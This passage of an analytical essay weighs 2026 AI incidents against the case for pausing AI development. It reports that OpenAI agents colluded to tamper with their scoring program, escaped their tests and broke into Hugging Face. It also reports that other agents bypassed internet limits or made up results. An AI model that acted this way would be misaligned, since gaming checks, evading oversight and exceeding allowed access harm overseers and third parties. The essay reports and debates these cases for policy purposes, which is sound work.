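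METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another safety group. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack. They had been looking together for a general way to fool or tamper with the program that scored their work.

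The damage was small. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents downloaded four private collections of code from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data, products or services. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that, according to the company, the only customer content they accessed was the solutions to the test. The agents also used an online workspace belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

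On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Meta reported a similar problem. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by the big AI companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That figure combines serious break-ins with cheating on a task, so it is better evidence of how common unwanted behaviour is than of how dangerous it is.

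None of these incidents was the tragedy Aaronson described. The closest may be the suicides that American families have blamed on chatbot conversations in lawsuits against AI companies. Those deaths are tragedies, but the companies dispute that their models caused them, and Aaronson probably meant something on a larger scale.

The Hugging Face attack closely matches the question that Elmore's critic left unanswered. AI agents escaped their developer's control, attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and were later stopped. Calling the attack "contained" is slightly generous, since its main phase ran from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th. Anyone who would have answered yes to the critic's question in 2023 should now accept some regulation before training, though this is still less than accepting a pause.

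### The November outages

In November some people briefly thought that AI had caused a much larger set of failures, which hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency between the 12th and the 17th. Flights across the country stopped for four and a half hours, the longest halt since the attacks of September 2001 (Khaleej Times, *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he believed superintelligence was responsible (Lichtenberg, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, 2026).

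Nobody has produced good evidence for Mullin's belief. The companies and agencies blamed their own upgrades and software faults and denied that rogue AI was involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*. In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out yet.

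Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, explained the NSA's failure differently. He said that somebody had used AI to find a serious security flaw in widely used software, and that the NSA's network went down after technicians installed the fix. If he is right, AI contributed to the outage but also helped defenders fix a flaw that hackers could have exploited. This is a real case of the kind Hunt imagined, in which people can argue indefinitely about whether to blame the AI.

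The insurance company Marsh said its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Experts suspect that hackers are using AI to launch more attacks. But two short periods at one company aren't enough to establish a trend, and clients may have become quicker to report incidents after a summer of alarming news.

### How much should one incident count?

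An incident is evidence of danger only if it was more likely to happen in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that frontier AI is heading for a catastrophic loss of control. She estimates that something like the Hugging Face attack had a 60% chance of happening by now if she is right to worry, and a 20% chance if she isn't, because careless testing could also produce one. Her new estimate should be

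(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

Someone who thinks careless testing made the attack equally likely in both worlds should stay at 5%, so it matters a good deal why the agents acted as they did.

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause, citing the summer's incidents. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the incidents hardly justified a pause. He blamed the people who set up the tests at Anthropic and Meta, who had given the models internet access by mistake. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Londoño thought it unfair to hold back a product because its testers made an error.

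Londoño concedes that the OpenAI case is stronger evidence of a loss of control. He compares the model to the monkey's paw in the horror story, which grants wishes in ways the wisher had not foreseen. He proposes building better test environments. OpenAI has since given him some support by admitting that it could have reacted sooner. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one of the company's teams had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

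Human error is a good explanation of how the agents got out, but it explains less of what they did afterwards, because nobody told hundreds of agents, even by mistake, to organise themselves and attack another company. It is also concerning if AI is safe only as long as its developers never make a mistake. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. The researchers could then learn how much of the behaviour came from the training and how much from the test, without anyone having to pause anything.

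Sanders also cited a Stanford team that used AI to help make new viruses. Londoño answers that these viruses infect bacteria and quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, so doctors might one day use them against drug-resistant infections. He is right that the research was good news for medicine. But it also shows that AI can help design a working virus, which someone worried about biological weapons could reasonably count as a small piece of evidence.

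The larger disagreement is about what stronger agents would do. Amodei thinks a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His worry depends on progress continuing to accelerate as AI helps build its successors, and much of the evidence he cites for this comes from the AI companies themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automation.

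Better measurements would help. OpenAI has proposed publishing how accurately each of its new models predicts text, as a rough gauge of how intelligent the models are becoming. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate the figure differently, which makes comparisons hard, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Monroe's request for a benchmark that shows the danger is therefore still fair. The incidents have shown that agents will do things their developers did not want, but there is no agreed way to measure how close they are to doing something disastrous.

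In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack gives a personal view that it was a major warning shot and might be the last we get. Nobody knows whether that is true, but Aaronson's test is sensible only if the first tragedy AI causes is one people can learn from.

### When companies stop themselves

After AI company employees published their "pacing the frontier" letter in July 2026, several companies held back their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training and other work with its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next flagship model until at least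 January 2027.

These pauses make Belrose's premise less persuasive, though they don't refute it, since it was about pauses that governments enforce. Her reader is supposed to find a pause on AI abnormal, which is harder when the leading developers have each stopped something within a few months. These developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and stopping cost them money.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that rival models had the same weakness. If this account is right, the US government has already enforced a pause on AI, though only on the use of particular models, not on training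 new ones.

Opponents of a moratorium can instead take the voluntary pauses as evidence that companies will stop when they need to, without a law. The White House has taken roughly this position. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In September, Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord that lets the companies meet and agree on safety standards among themselves.

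However, the companies' pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancelled release. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's delay doesn't cover its smaller research projects. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

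Competitors who agree to slow down together might also be violating antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei, who has done the most to promote voluntary pacing, says that only legislation can ensure that most companies comply.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, wants its benefits, and believes that companies can make it safe. Yet he proposes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Regulators could extend the wait or block a model that was too dangerous. A compulsory halt to one use of a model is a narrow moratorium, so he and some supporters of a pause disagree more about how much to stop, and for how long, than about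 whether to stop.

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company is writing rules to protect itself from competitors. The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale eleven days before Amodei published his second essay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, says a slowdown would save the laboratories money, because each new model costs more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He says real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public, and business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important.

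Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Karpf treats his suspicion of AI executives as a reason for more outside control, while Sacks treats his as a reason for less. Neither man's suspicion shows whether Amodei is right about the danger. People with a financial interest also disagree. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until he resigned in November, opposed the slowdown. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

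### Dangerous AI and a useful pause

Supporters of a pause have to show that AI is dangerous and that a pause would make it less so. Most of the new evidence from 2026 is about the danger. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that American voters want a pause on AI itself. If he is right, elected politicians have a reason to listen, but voters' support doesn't show that a pause would work.

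The best new evidence that a pause would help is the behaviour of current models. Belrose objected in 2023 that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which could teach them little. Researchers now have models that conspire to cheat on tests and break out of sealed environments. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong, and thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens Belrose's objection considerably. But researchers have these models only because developers kept going after 2023, and she could say that stronger models will teach them even more. Amodei gives no measurement of how quickly alignment research would reduce the risk.

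The downsides of a pause are as disputed as they were in 2023. Londoño thinks a pause would take away the technological lead of people who defend computer systems, because attackers can make up for weaker models with more staff and would eventually catch up. This is a serious worry if defenders stop training models while attackers continue. If everyone stops, attackers wouldn't get stronger models either, though they would still get better at using the ones they have.

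Amir doubts that everyone would stop, since neither Washington nor Beijing could check that the other had. He points out that within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, a Chinese company was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers behind the untried October proposal for a ten-year halt built into chips, think enforcement is more feasible because a few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain. They told Nautilus that people could keep using existing models under the plan, which would preserve many of the benefits that opponents of a pause fear losing.

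The companies' own pauses could provide some evidence, but they have been too short to test Belrose's predictions. A six-week delay won't drive research abroad, and it gives chips little time to improve before training resumes. It could still show whether extra time makes a model safer, if a company announced beforehand which safety tests it hoped to improve on and published the results afterwards, including any that got worse.

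Without such evidence, two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about a pause. Take the person whose estimate rose from 5% to 14% after the Hugging Face attack, and suppose again that a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a pause. If a pause has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10%, so the attack should have changed her mind. If the chance is one in twenty, the threshold is 20%, and she should still oppose a pause. She would need to learn more about what a pause would achieve, and she might learn very little about that from another break-in by AI agents.
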